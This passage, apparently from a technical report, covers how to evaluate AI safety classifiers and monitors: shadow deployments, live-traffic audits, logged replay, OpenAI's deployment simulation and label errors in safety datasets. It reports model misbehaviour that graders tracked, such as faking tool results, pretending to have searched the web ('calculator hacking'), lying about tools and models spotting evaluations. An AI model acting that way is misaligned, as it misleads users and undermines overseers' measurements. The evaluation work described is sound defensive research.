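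3. The software logs the score, the decision the candidate would have made, the time it took and any errors.
4. Engineers break down the flag rate by product, language and conversation length, and investigate any sudden cluster of flags.
5. Reviewers read a sample of conversations and label them.
6. Engineers fix what they find and repeat the run. If the results are good, the operator turns on enforcement for a small share of traffic and gradually expands it, which is called a canary deployment.

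The run should be long enough to include different days and uses. Cunningham and colleagues ran theirs for a month.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes the same precaution in a gateway that relays a company's requests to several AI vendors. Administrators introduce new usage controls with enforcement off, while they and the users watch what the controls would do. A rule enabled immediately would count usage from before the change and could block people at once.

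A shadow deployment blocks nobody, so it can't measure whether users would retry or leave after being blocked, or how attackers would adapt. It can also distort the count of flags. Suppose the candidate classifier would have stopped a conversation at its third message. In the shadow deployment, the user sends ten more messages, and the candidate flags six of them. The log then contains seven flags where enforcement might have produced one, or several if the user had kept retrying.

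The existing safeguards also affect the results. If the current classifier blocks a request before the model answers, a candidate classifier that reads replies has nothing to score. The shadow run then covers only the traffic that the current classifier lets through, and the candidate may behave differently once it replaces the current one.

Shadow runs also measure the effects of delay incompletely. Uber's classifier has to approve each request before the agent runs and each reply before the user receives it. The chosen model took a median of 95 milliseconds per check. A shadow run can record such times under real load, but it can't show whether users mind waiting, because the checks don't hold up their replies.

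An operator can measure these reactions with a canary deployment by assigning users to it at random and comparing how often users in each group retry, complain or return the next day. If there was no classifier before, the comparison group goes unprotected, the objection Horta Ribeiro and colleagues raise to experiments on moderation. An operator replacing an older classifier can avoid this by keeping the old one running for everyone else.

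### What the flag rate reveals without labels

An operator knows the flag rate of a shadow deployment immediately. With prevalence π, it is the sum of the flagged violations and the false alarms, each as a share of all requests:

flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Neither term can be negative, so the second can't be larger than the flag rate. This limits the false-positive rate:

FPR ≤ flag rate / (1 − π)

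If the flag rate is 0.05% and at most 1% of requests violate the policy, the false-positive rate is at most 0.0505%. If as many as 10% violate it, the bound rises only to 0.056%. The operator therefore needs only a rough upper limit on prevalence to bound the false-positive rate. The rate reaches this bound only if the classifier catches no violations.

With true- and false-positive rates from replay, an operator could also try to work out prevalence:

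π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a flag rate of 0.05%, a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.04%, prevalence is about 0.011%, or one request in 9,000. If the false-positive rate were really 0.05%, which is one more false alarm per 10,000 harmless requests, prevalence would be zero. The formula is of little practical use when violations are this rare, because an evaluator would need about 600,000 harmless examples resembling live traffic to measure a false-positive rate of 0.04% to within 0.005 percentage points.

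### Auditing live traffic for misses

The main objection to live measurement is that live traffic lacks labels. Reviewers can supply some by reading a sample. If a classifier flags 500 of 1,000,000 conversations, and reviewers read all 500 and find 100 harmful ones, its precision is 20%. The other 400 are false positives, so the false-positive rate is about 0.04%.

Recall is harder to estimate. Reviewers next read a random 5,000 of the 999,500 unflagged conversations and find no violations. When a random sample of n contains no cases, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n, or 0.06% for this sample. Across 999,500 conversations, that is up to about 600 missed violations. After reading 5,500 conversations in total, reviewers can therefore only place recall between about 14% (100/700) and 100%.

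Evaluators can estimate recall better by sampling where misses are more likely. The classifier has scored every conversation, so they take the 10,000 unflagged ones with the highest scores, read a random 2,000 and find 10 violations. Each conversation in the sample represents five in the group, so they estimate 10 × 5 = 50 misses. The classifier caught 100 violations, so if the rest of the unflagged traffic contains none, estimated recall is 100/150, or 67%.

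| Group | Conversations | Read | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Highest-scoring unflagged | 10,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 50 |
| All other unflagged | 989,500 | about 4,950 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to about 600 |

The 67% recall estimate is uncertain for two reasons. It rests on only ten violations, so chance alone puts the plausible range at roughly 25 to 90 misses, or a recall between 53% and 80%. The larger problem is the 989,500 low-scoring conversations in the last row. The second sample did nothing to rule out violations among them, and if there were 600, recall would be about 13%. To be reasonably confident that there were no more than 50, reviewers would have to read about 59,000 of these conversations and find no violations, which would take nearly 1,000 hours at a minute each.

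Operators can look for harmful content that the classifier scored too low by using other signals, such as a second classifier built differently or reports from users. Facebook users, for example, can report comments that the classifier missed. Reports are less useful for a private chatbot, because the person who asked for a harmful answer is usually the only one who sees it. An operator can also have a language model read a larger sample first, although the model's mistakes then affect the estimate.

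Snowflake has published a review of its own detector's flags. The company ran the detector on a frozen snapshot of its internal data, and reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions:

| Outcome | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all 28 undecided sessions were violations, precision would be only 8%. Most false alarms were legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks. To tell the difference, reviewers had to find out who had set the goal and whether that person had permission.

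Snowflake reported these figures itself, and nobody outside the company can check them. It says they don't represent accuracy in production, since the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The review also can't be used to estimate recall, because it covered only flagged sessions. It does give a realistic picture of the harmless activity that sets off this detector inside a software company, which an outside evaluator would have struggled to invent.

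### Privacy limits on review

An audit requires someone to read conversations that users may have considered private. Reading random conversations matters most for measuring recall, but it is also the hardest to justify, because reviewers don't have the reason to suspect a violation that a flag would give them. In the example above, the 5,000 random conversations contained no violations, so each reading intruded on a user who had done nothing wrong.

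Snowflake's system replaces identities with aliases and removes sensitive data before the detector's model processes a session. If a final scan still finds sensitive data, the system rejects the whole session. This protects users, but it can bias the evaluation because sessions with passwords or personal records may be more likely to involve misuse. Redaction can also remove details that reviewers need to judge whether someone had permission.

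Some questions can be answered without reading individual messages. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues removed identities from their data and analysed it only in aggregate. They could count later deletions and comments this way, but they couldn't have established whether a particular deletion was correct. Similarly, an operator that promises not to keep conversations can count flags as they happen but can't label the conversations afterwards.

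### Simulated traffic and the DARPA tests

Evaluators who can't use real traffic may try to simulate it. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory did so for DARPA, the US defence research agency, to test intrusion detectors, programs that look for attackers on a computer network. In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lippmann, Fried and colleagues explain that they first considered recording traffic on a working network. They rejected this because it would have released private information and weakened security, and live attacks could have damaged the network. They also considered removing private details from recorded traffic, but someone would have had to examine every email, file transfer and browsing session.

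For the 1998 test, the team built a simulated Air Force base. Programs imitated secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing the web and editing files. The software generated some of the emails using word-pair statistics from about 10,000 real messages. The team launched more than 300 attacks over nine weeks, and six research groups ran their detectors on the last two weeks without knowing where the attacks were. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems caught between 63% and 93% of the attacks whose types had appeared in the training data, but missed roughly half of the attacks of new types.

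McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (November 2000) criticised the tests, mainly for their background traffic. False alarms should come only from that traffic, yet McHugh found no published evidence that the simulated traffic set off as many as real traffic would. Real networks carry odd but legitimate data, such as malformed fragments and sudden floods of messages from badly written software, and some of it is indistinguishable from an attack. As far as he could tell, the designers hadn't considered including such data.

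The simulated network also seemed to carry too little traffic. On the four days McHugh checked, it carried between about 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. He expected false alarms to rise in proportion to traffic, so ten a day on the simulated base could mean 100 or more on a network like the university building's. Lippmann and colleagues wrote that a system with hundreds of false alarms a day would be almost unusable.

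McHugh asked whether the flaws mattered and answered "Perhaps and perhaps not", since many good experiments use artificial conditions. He didn't show that the results were wrong, but he argued that the experimenters had to demonstrate that the conditions didn't affect the outcome, and that they had apparently run no pilot study to do so. He also said he knew of no other large-scale attempt to evaluate these systems objectively.

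An operator of a safety classifier can do the check that McHugh wanted without labelling anything, by comparing how often the classifier flags the stored harmless set with how often it flags live traffic in a shadow deployment. If it flags 1% of the stored set but only 0.05% of live requests, the stored set is harder than real traffic and overstates the false-positive rate on live traffic. A higher flag rate on live traffic would need more investigation, because it could come from extra false alarms or from real violations.

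## The case for replaying logged conversations

An operator can avoid much of the mismatch between stored examples and live traffic by building the stored set from its own recent traffic. In logged replay, evaluators save a fixed random sample of users' conversations with the deployed system and run classifiers on it. The sample contains the harmless requests that users send, in realistic proportions, and engineers can test every new version on the same conversations, which a shadow deployment doesn't allow.

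### Comparing two classifiers on a frozen log

To decide whether a new version of a classifier should replace the old one, an evaluator can proceed like this:

1. The evaluator samples conversations uniformly from recent logs, so that each has the same chance of selection whether or not the old version flagged it.
2. The evaluator freezes the sample, including system prompts, tool output, replies and the decisions that the classifier made at the time.
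3. A script runs the old and new versions on the frozen copy and stores their scores.
4. The evaluator sets the new version's threshold so that both versions flag the same number of conversations, which keeps the comparison fair.
5. Reviewers label the conversations that only one version flagged.

If the classifier judges single messages, the evaluator should sample messages rather than conversations. A conversation with 50 messages is then 50 times as likely to contribute to the sample as one with a single message, which is appropriate because it gives the classifier 50 times as many chances to err.

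Suppose the sample has a million conversations and each version flags 500 of them:

| Flagged by | Conversations | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 340 | not labelled | not labelled |
| Old version only | 160 | 20 | 140 |
| New version only | 160 | 45 | 115 |
| Neither | 999,340 | not labelled | not labelled |

The new version catches 25 more violations and raises 25 fewer false alarms. These numbers must match because both versions raise the same total number of flags, so each extra violation caught replaces a false alarm. McNemar's test on the 45 and the 20 gives z = 25/√65 ≈ 3.1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Reviewers had to read only 320 conversations for this comparison.

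The disagreements show that the new version has higher recall, but not how much higher. The increase is 25/V, where V is the number of violations in the whole sample, including any that both versions missed. If V is 250, recall rises by 10 percentage points, and if V is 1,000, it rises by 2.5.

A frozen log also contains replies from the model that was running at the time. This is fine if the operator is changing only the classifier. If the operator is also replacing the protected model, an output classifier will soon have to classify different kinds of replies, so evaluators need to generate test replies with the new model.

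### OpenAI's deployment simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays logged conversations to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. OpenAI samples user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message (the prefix), and discards everything after it. The candidate model then writes the next reply.

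An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. Graders then label every reply. Each grader is GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI language model, with a fixed prompt for one category of misbehaviour. The share of replies it labels as misbehaviour is the forecast for that category. After release, the team runs the same graders on replies from real traffic and compares the rates with the forecasts.

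The study covers four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. The 20 categories range from disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, to misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. All were rare, with realised rates for GPT-5.4 between 2.2 and 322 per 100,000 replies.

Williams and colleagues analysed the earlier releases retrospectively, so only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcome, and some of those came after release. The team discloses that it registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model came out. It then improved the pipeline and registered new ones on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results.

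### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with Challenging Prompts, a set of production prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.4 system card (the safety report published with the model) that error rates on this set are not representative of average traffic. The comparison covers nine categories of disallowed content and three changes of model. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

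The gap is weaker evidence than the percentages make it look, because the two methods had different results in only five cases. Three of these concerned extremism, where Challenging Prompts had drawn no unsafe reply from any of the models and so predicted no change, which the paper counts as wrong. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. Nine of the 13 cases also come from the retrospective analyses. Simulation still has a practical advantage because it works for any category with a grader, while Challenging Prompts covered only disallowed content. Across all the tracked categories, simulation predicted 84% of the larger changes correctly.

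### Predicting the rate itself

Across 60 pairs of category and release, predicted and realised rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

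A high correlation is easier to achieve here than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about 100 times as common as others under both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In the rates that Williams and colleagues publish for GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlate with the outcomes at about 0.88. Using the previous model's rates unchanged as the forecast gives a correlation of about 0.87.

The team had predicted that simulation would beat this naive forecast, and overall it didn't (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the observed result. With K cases of misbehaviour in N replies, the score is

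−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. Simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories but a slightly worse average. It was usually closer than the naive forecast where the real rate had changed by at least 1.5 times (8 of 11 categories) and usually further off where it hadn't (3 of 9). That makes sense, since the old rate is hard to beat when nothing changes. But an evaluator doesn't know beforehand which categories will change, and so can't pick the better method for each.

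The average also depends heavily on a few common behaviours. For fabricated facts, simulation predicted 127 cases per 100,000 replies, the previous rate was 268, and the outcome was 322. Without that category, simulation would have done better on average. For lying about tools, simulation predicted a rate of 198, close to the outcome of 207, while the previous rate was only 65. Overall, simulation seems to have predicted the outcomes about as well as the previous rates did.

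Simulation did somewhat better than rate forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, scoring better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). However, the team corrected an error in that baseline after seeing the outcomes and says the result shouldn't count as confirmatory. The baseline was also fragile because the team used only three earlier models to fit each category's line for converting test scores into production rates. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line gave a rate of 0.7 cases per 100,000 and simulation gave 12.0, while the actual rate was 11.4.

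### Environment error and prefix error

The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer estimate.

A forecast like this can fail because users' conversations have changed since the log was made, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the system that users have. To separate the causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies to prefixes from its own deployment. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the misbehaviour rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, r(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate when it answers prefixes from its own, and r(5.4) for the rate in production. Then

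r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left-hand bracket is the prefix error, the ratio of two rates that differ only in the conversations used. The right-hand bracket is the environment error. Its two rates use conversations from the same deployment and differ only in the machinery around the model. The errors multiply, so they can cancel. A prefix error of 2 and an environment error of 0.5 would produce a perfect forecast by luck.

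The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched production perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main fault was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one serving users, and says it has since fixed this. Forecasting a later release with the corrected pipeline would test that explanation.

Tools make the environment harder to reproduce. An agent may edit files or send network requests, and evaluators can't let an untested model do that on live systems. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and had a third model pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session. At first it picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs. The share rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator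 had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

Real prefixes also make it harder for the model to notice the test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, which can also affect the evaluation of a classifier when the protected model writes new replies or supplies the activations for a probe.

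### Repeating the exercise with WildChat

To test whether outsiders could use the method, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply, then compared the resulting rates of misbehavior with those in production. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, versus 1.75 with recent production data. Using WildChat, the researchers also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, versus 50% for guessing. This result is modest, but the conversations were two to three years old and came from users of much weaker models.

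A companion post by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, is less favourable to WildChat. Six of the post's categories, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, are closely tied to agentic use. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. WildChat contains little agentic use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

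The two documents also give different figures for the mean error for misaligned behaviour. When graders could read the models' private reasoning, it was 2.5 times in the paper and 3.6 times in the post. Without the reasoning, it was 3.1 and 4.0 times. Sheahan and Carroll attribute such differences to having added o3 and GPT-5 to the paper's three models. Their list of categories also differs slightly, with 19 instead of 20.

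Extra models can't fully explain the 37-fold figure, because it doesn't fit the post's own averages. The six agentic categories are among eight categories of misaligned behaviour. An error of this kind is never below 1, so if the six averaged at least 37-fold, all eight would average at least 28-fold, not 3.6-fold. According to the post, the 37-fold figure is based on "raw" errors, which can become enormous when a rate is close to zero. The paper avoids this by adding half a case to every count before dividing. The figure is therefore better evidence that errors are larger in agentic categories than of how much larger they are. A separate test that allowed for sampling noise also found significantly larger errors in these categories.

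### From model misbehaviour to classifier error

OpenAI's study measures how often models misbehave according to fixed graders, not how often a safety classifier is wrong. The same graders produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so their mistakes can go unnoticed. If a grader missed half of all hateful replies in both, the forecast would still match the outcome.

But a grader that labels replies as violating or not is itself a kind of safety classifier, and the rates in the study are its flag rates. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that logged replay can predict a classifier's flag rate on later traffic, usually to within a factor of about two. An operator could use replay to estimate how many conversations a new classifier would block or send to reviewers, and could check the estimate after launch.

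An operator can't tell from the study how many of those flags would be right. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would add about 10 false flags per 100,000, more than the realised rate for 5 of the 20 categories.

The two sources of error also apply differently to classifiers. A classifier that scores stored text doesn't need a simulated environment, since the log already contains the replies and tool results. The operator still has to run it in the production configuration, but most of the problems with calculator hacking couldn't occur. Changes in users' conversations would remain a problem. The 2.5-fold limit on prefix error is encouraging, but it describes how one model's misbehaviour varied between two sets of conversations, and a classifier's false alarms might vary more.

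### Logs made under an older system

A log records what users did while a particular model and a particular filter were running. The filter can bias a comparison badly if the operator keeps only the conversations that it let through. Suppose users send 1,000 violating requests and the old classifier blocks 900. A new classifier would catch 700 of those 900 and 60 of the other 100:

| | Old classifier | New classifier |
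|---|---|---|
| Recall on all 1,000 violations | 90% | 76% |
| Recall on the 100 left in the log | 0% | 60% |

The new classifier is worse, but it looks far better on this log because the log contains only the old classifier's failures. Operators can prevent this by storing blocked requests as well as allowed ones.

As in a shadow deployment, a blocked request has no reply for an output classifier to score. Evaluators can have the model write one in an isolated run, as in deployment simulation, so that no user receives it, but they can't recover the rest of the conversation. If the old classifier stopped a gradual attack at the third message, the log doesn't contain the later messages in which a weaker classifier would have had more chances to catch it. The log may instead contain the user's rephrased attempts, which were written to get past the old classifier and may be easier for a new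 one to catch.

The old model also influences the log, since users' later messages respond to its replies. Williams and colleagues measured the effect of using the previous model's prefixes and found it fairly small. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. Both findings come from successive models in one series, and the team warns that they don't show the method would still work after a step change in what a model can do. The findings also concern average rates of misbehaviour, so they don't show how users would react to a new filter that blocks different things.

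A uniform sample represents only the conversations that are eligible for it. OpenAI included ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models. The main study left out:

- Temporary Chats, a mode for conversations that users don't want kept in their history
- business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise
- developers who reach the models through OpenAI's programming interface
- users of Codex, its coding agent
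- OpenAI's own employees
- any conversation with a file attached

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates describe only this filtered traffic. For a safety classifier, the missing traffic may matter more than its size suggests, because people who plan to misuse a chatbot have a reason to choose the settings that keep their data out of the log. If excluded users sent 40% of requests and broke the policy three times as often as other users, overall prevalence would be 1.8 times the prevalence in the log. Sampling more from the same log wouldn't correct this. The operator would need a separate sample from each excluded group, or at least its flag rate.

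Logged conversations also become outdated. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one deployment than between a model and its successor, so they suggest sampling from the most recent traffic.

### Rare harms and stratified sampling

Violations are as rare in a representative log as in the traffic it came from. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its simulation at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages.

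Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. Because a rarer behaviour could fall short of ten cases by chance, they could confidently rule out only behaviours with a rate of about 0.003% or more, or about 20 expected cases in 700,000 conversations. They found no new misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic. In the earlier releases, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

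Their proposed remedy for rare harms, which they leave to future work, is stratified sampling. As in the audit of live traffic, evaluators sample risky groups more heavily and then correct for it. If group h makes up a share W of the log and has a failure rate p in the sample, the overall rate is

rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …

Suppose a quick screening model picks out the riskiest 1% of 10 million logged conversations. Evaluators replay 50,000 conversations from that group and 50,000 from the rest, and find 50 failures in the first sample and none in the other. The estimated failure rate across the log is 0.01 × 0.1% + 0.99 × 0 = 0.001%, or one in 100,000. A uniform sample of 100,000 conversations would have contained about one failure, too few for a useful estimate.

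The correction is only as reliable as the screening. If evaluators find no failures among 50,000 low-risk conversations, the failure rate in that group could still be as high as 0.006%, which would make the true overall rate about seven times the estimate. Evaluators testing a classifier should at least use some signal other than its own scores to form the groups.

Several other methods try to make rare failures easier to study. OpenAI has announced LASER, which combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the most useful data for safety evaluation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* makes harmful replies, rather than harmful conversations, more common. It creates unsafe versions of a model, samples replies from them, and corrects for the real model producing those replies less often. The standard correction weights each harmful reply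 by p/q, where p is its probability under the real model and q is its probability under the unsafe one. A reply that is 1,000 times more likely from the unsafe model counts as a thousandth of a case.

Replaying logged conversations estimates the chance of a harmful reply to a given prompt, so it depends on having the right prompts. Williams and colleagues concede that if a new tool makes new kinds of harm possible, old conversations may never reveal them, however evaluators sample. OpenAI therefore uses red-teaming and other adversarial tests alongside replay.

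## Whether the labels in a static dataset can serve as ground truth

A label records how particular annotators judged one text under one policy at one time. Evaluators treat it as the truth when they count a classifier's errors, but other annotators or another policy might have produced a different label. How much this matters depends on the rate they want to measure. If one label in 50 is wrong, they can roughly measure a recall of 80%, but they can't measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

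### Where wrong labels come from

Annotators disagree about borderline cases. The usual measure of their agreement is kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which language models debate whether a reply breaks a written policy. To test the tool, the researchers had three people label replies to nine kinds of attack. The labelers' agreement had a kappa of 0.786, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance agreement was 50%, two labelers would have agreed on about 89% of the replies.

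Some labels are based on how a prompt was made, without anyone reading the prompt to check. For example, XSafety and MultiJail collect prompts meant to elicit unsafe content from models. *PolyGuard* (2025), which presents a moderation tool for 17 languages, notes that a few of these prompts are innocuous. An evaluator who labels the whole collection harmful would penalise a classifier for correctly allowing the innocuous ones.

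Synthetic conversations have a similar problem, because the model that writes them may not follow its instructions. *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection* (2026) presents text-message scam conversations labeled by how the victim responded. In an earlier version of the dataset, 49.8% of the labels didn't match the conversation. An automated audit of the new version corrected 439 of 10,985 labels, or about 4%. A stricter audit then flagged another 5,734 possible errors that still needed manual review, so the true error rate could be well above 4%.

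A third kind of error occurs when a prompt's label is used to judge a reply, or a reply's label is used to judge a prompt. BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, labels replies, and the same prompt can appear with both a safe reply and an unsafe one, so its labels can't be used to determine whether an input classifier should have blocked the prompt. If a user asks for help with a burglary and the model refuses, the prompt is harmful but the exchange may be harmless. Scoring an exchange classifier against the prompt's label would then count letting the exchange through as an error, even though a policy on harmful assistance would allow it.

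Finally, the dataset's policy may differ from the deployer's. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) relabels BeaverTails and two other datasets because its criteria differ from theirs. *PolyGuard* creates two sets of "ground truth" labels for the same prompts by giving GPT-4o two different policies. It also merges the separate labels in OpenAI's moderation dataset for sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm, so that a text with any of them counts as unsafe. A fiction-writing service that allows violent stories would need different labels. A deployer's policy may also match the dataset's at first and later change.

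### What audits have found

Suleymanov and colleagues also used their tool to audit existing datasets. The audit changed 14.67% of labels for BeaverTails and 14.44% for ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots. The three auditors checked only items that the tool had flagged and changed a label only when they all agreed, so these percentages aren't error rates for a random sample. The procedure also favours the tool, because it corrects labels that count against it and leaves errors that it shares. A fairer audit would include a random sample of items on which the tool and the dataset agreed.

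Some of the disputed labels reflect policy more than carelessness. In JailJudge, another dataset, a model's reply recommending cinnamon and raw eggs for diabetes is labelled safe. Suleymanov and colleagues call it unsafe because the policy of MLCommons, an industry consortium, prohibits misleading information. In another example, a chatbot agrees to help with a fake news article but doesn't write it. Whether that counts as a violation depends on whether the policy covers promises to help.

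*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) compared dataset labels with those of a model judge, GPT-5-Nano, which labeled texts by applying a written policy. The judge agreed with the dataset on 93.0% of 11,708 WildGuardMix items and 91.9% of 16,422 PKU-SafeRLHF items. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower for WildGuardMix (0.766) than for PKU-SafeRLHF (0.838). Most WildGuardMix items are safe, so the judge and the dataset would agree on about 70% of them by chance, compared with about 50% for PKU-SafeRLHF.

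Detailed labels are less reliable than a simple safe or unsafe label. For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' actions, five reviewers checked every item after automatic filtering. They reversed only 5 safe or unsafe verdicts, but made 165 corrections to the labels for the source of the risk, the type of failure and the resulting harm. Error rates for individual categories of harm therefore need to be read with more caution than overall rates.

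Selecting difficult examples makes label errors more common. Some benchmark builders keep only the items that existing models are marked wrong on, which includes mislabelled items that the models judged correctly. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied this in image benchmarks and found that wrong labels caused 48% of the errors that 36 other models made on such images. The hard subset of OR-Bench may have the same problem. Cui and colleagues estimated, under one assumption, that 1.8% of the full set's 80,000 prompts are toxic, which would be 1,440 prompts. The hard subset contains only about 1,000 prompts, chosen because several models refused them, and models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts. Toxic prompts mislabelled as safe could therefore make up a large share of the subset.

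### A false-positive rate of 2% for a perfect classifier

Suppose a replay set has 1,000 items labelled harmless, but 20 of them (2%) are really harmful. A perfect classifier flags those 20 and nothing else, and the evaluator records a false-positive rate of 2%. If e is the share of harmless labels that are wrong, then

measured FPR = (1 − e) × FPR + e × TPR

where TPR is the classifier's true-positive rate on the mislabelled items. Three classifiers would have these results on average:

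| Classifier | True FPR | TPR on mislabelled items | Flags | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 20 | 2.0% |
| Good | 0.1% | 90% | 19 | 1.9% |
| Poor | 0.5% | 50% | 15 | 1.5% |

The measured ranking is the reverse of the true one. The poor classifier raises five times as many false alarms as the good one, but it looks best because it misses half of the harmful items. When the true false-alarm rate is near 0.1%, real false alarms contribute about one flag, while the mislabelled items contribute up to 20. Replaying the set more often doesn't help, because the same 20 items are mislabelled every time.

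Reviewers can easily repair this error by rereading the 20 or so flagged items and correcting any wrong labels, ideally without knowing which classifier flagged them. The set would still be too small to measure rates this low, since even a classifier with no false alarms on 1,000 truly harmless items could have a false-positive rate of up to 0.3%.

Recall is less sensitive. If a share e of the items labelled harmful are really harmless, then

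measured TPR = (1 − e) × TPR + e × FPR

If 2% of the examples labeled harmful are actually benign, and the false-positive rate is negligible, classifiers with true recalls of 90% and 80% will have measured recalls of 88.2% and 78.4%. If 15% are mislabeled, the measured recalls fall to 76.5% and 68%. The better classifier still scores higher, although the gap shrinks. But a perfect classifier could score only 98% with 2% mislabeled and 85% with 15% mislabeled, so neither dataset could confirm a recall of 99%.

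### Labels for live traffic

Live traffic avoids some of these problems because human reviewers can apply the deployer's current policy to the whole conversation. Reviewers still disagree, and their working conditions can bias them. For example, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of systems that recommend titles missing from a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form showed reviewers the model judge's verdict, which biases them towards agreeing with it.

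Many operators use model judges because human review is slow. OpenAI used them in its deployment simulation, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these graders may be imperfect even though they were validated. At Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, a model judge labels a sample of posts every day to estimate how often users view content that breaks the rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that this cut costs more than tenfold and labelling time about fifteenfold. They compare a judge's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers before using it, and they still send a random subsample to people afterwards.

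A judge has its own false positives. If 0.1% of views involve a violation, and the judge wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless views as violations, about half of the views it marks are harmless. Dobi and colleagues therefore design their prompts mainly to avoid false positives, even though this can lower recall somewhat. They add that most of these errors involve material close to the policy line, so the policy's wording may be part of the cause.

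### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If an evaluator knows how often the judge errs, the Rogan–Gladen correction can remove the average effect of those errors. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. The evaluator first measures the judge's true- and false-positive rates on a calibration set that people have labelled. The judge then labels a large sample of traffic and marks a fraction f of it as harmful. The corrected estimate of prevalence is

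π = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the same formula that infers prevalence from a classifier's flag rate, and it becomes unstable for the same reason when violations are rare. Suppose the judge has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, but the evaluator's estimate of the false-positive rate is off by 0.2 percentage points:

| True prevalence | Judge marks as harmful | Corrected, assuming 0.8% FPR | Corrected, assuming 1.2% FPR |
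|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.8% | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 1.22% | 0.78% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 0.32% | −0.13% |

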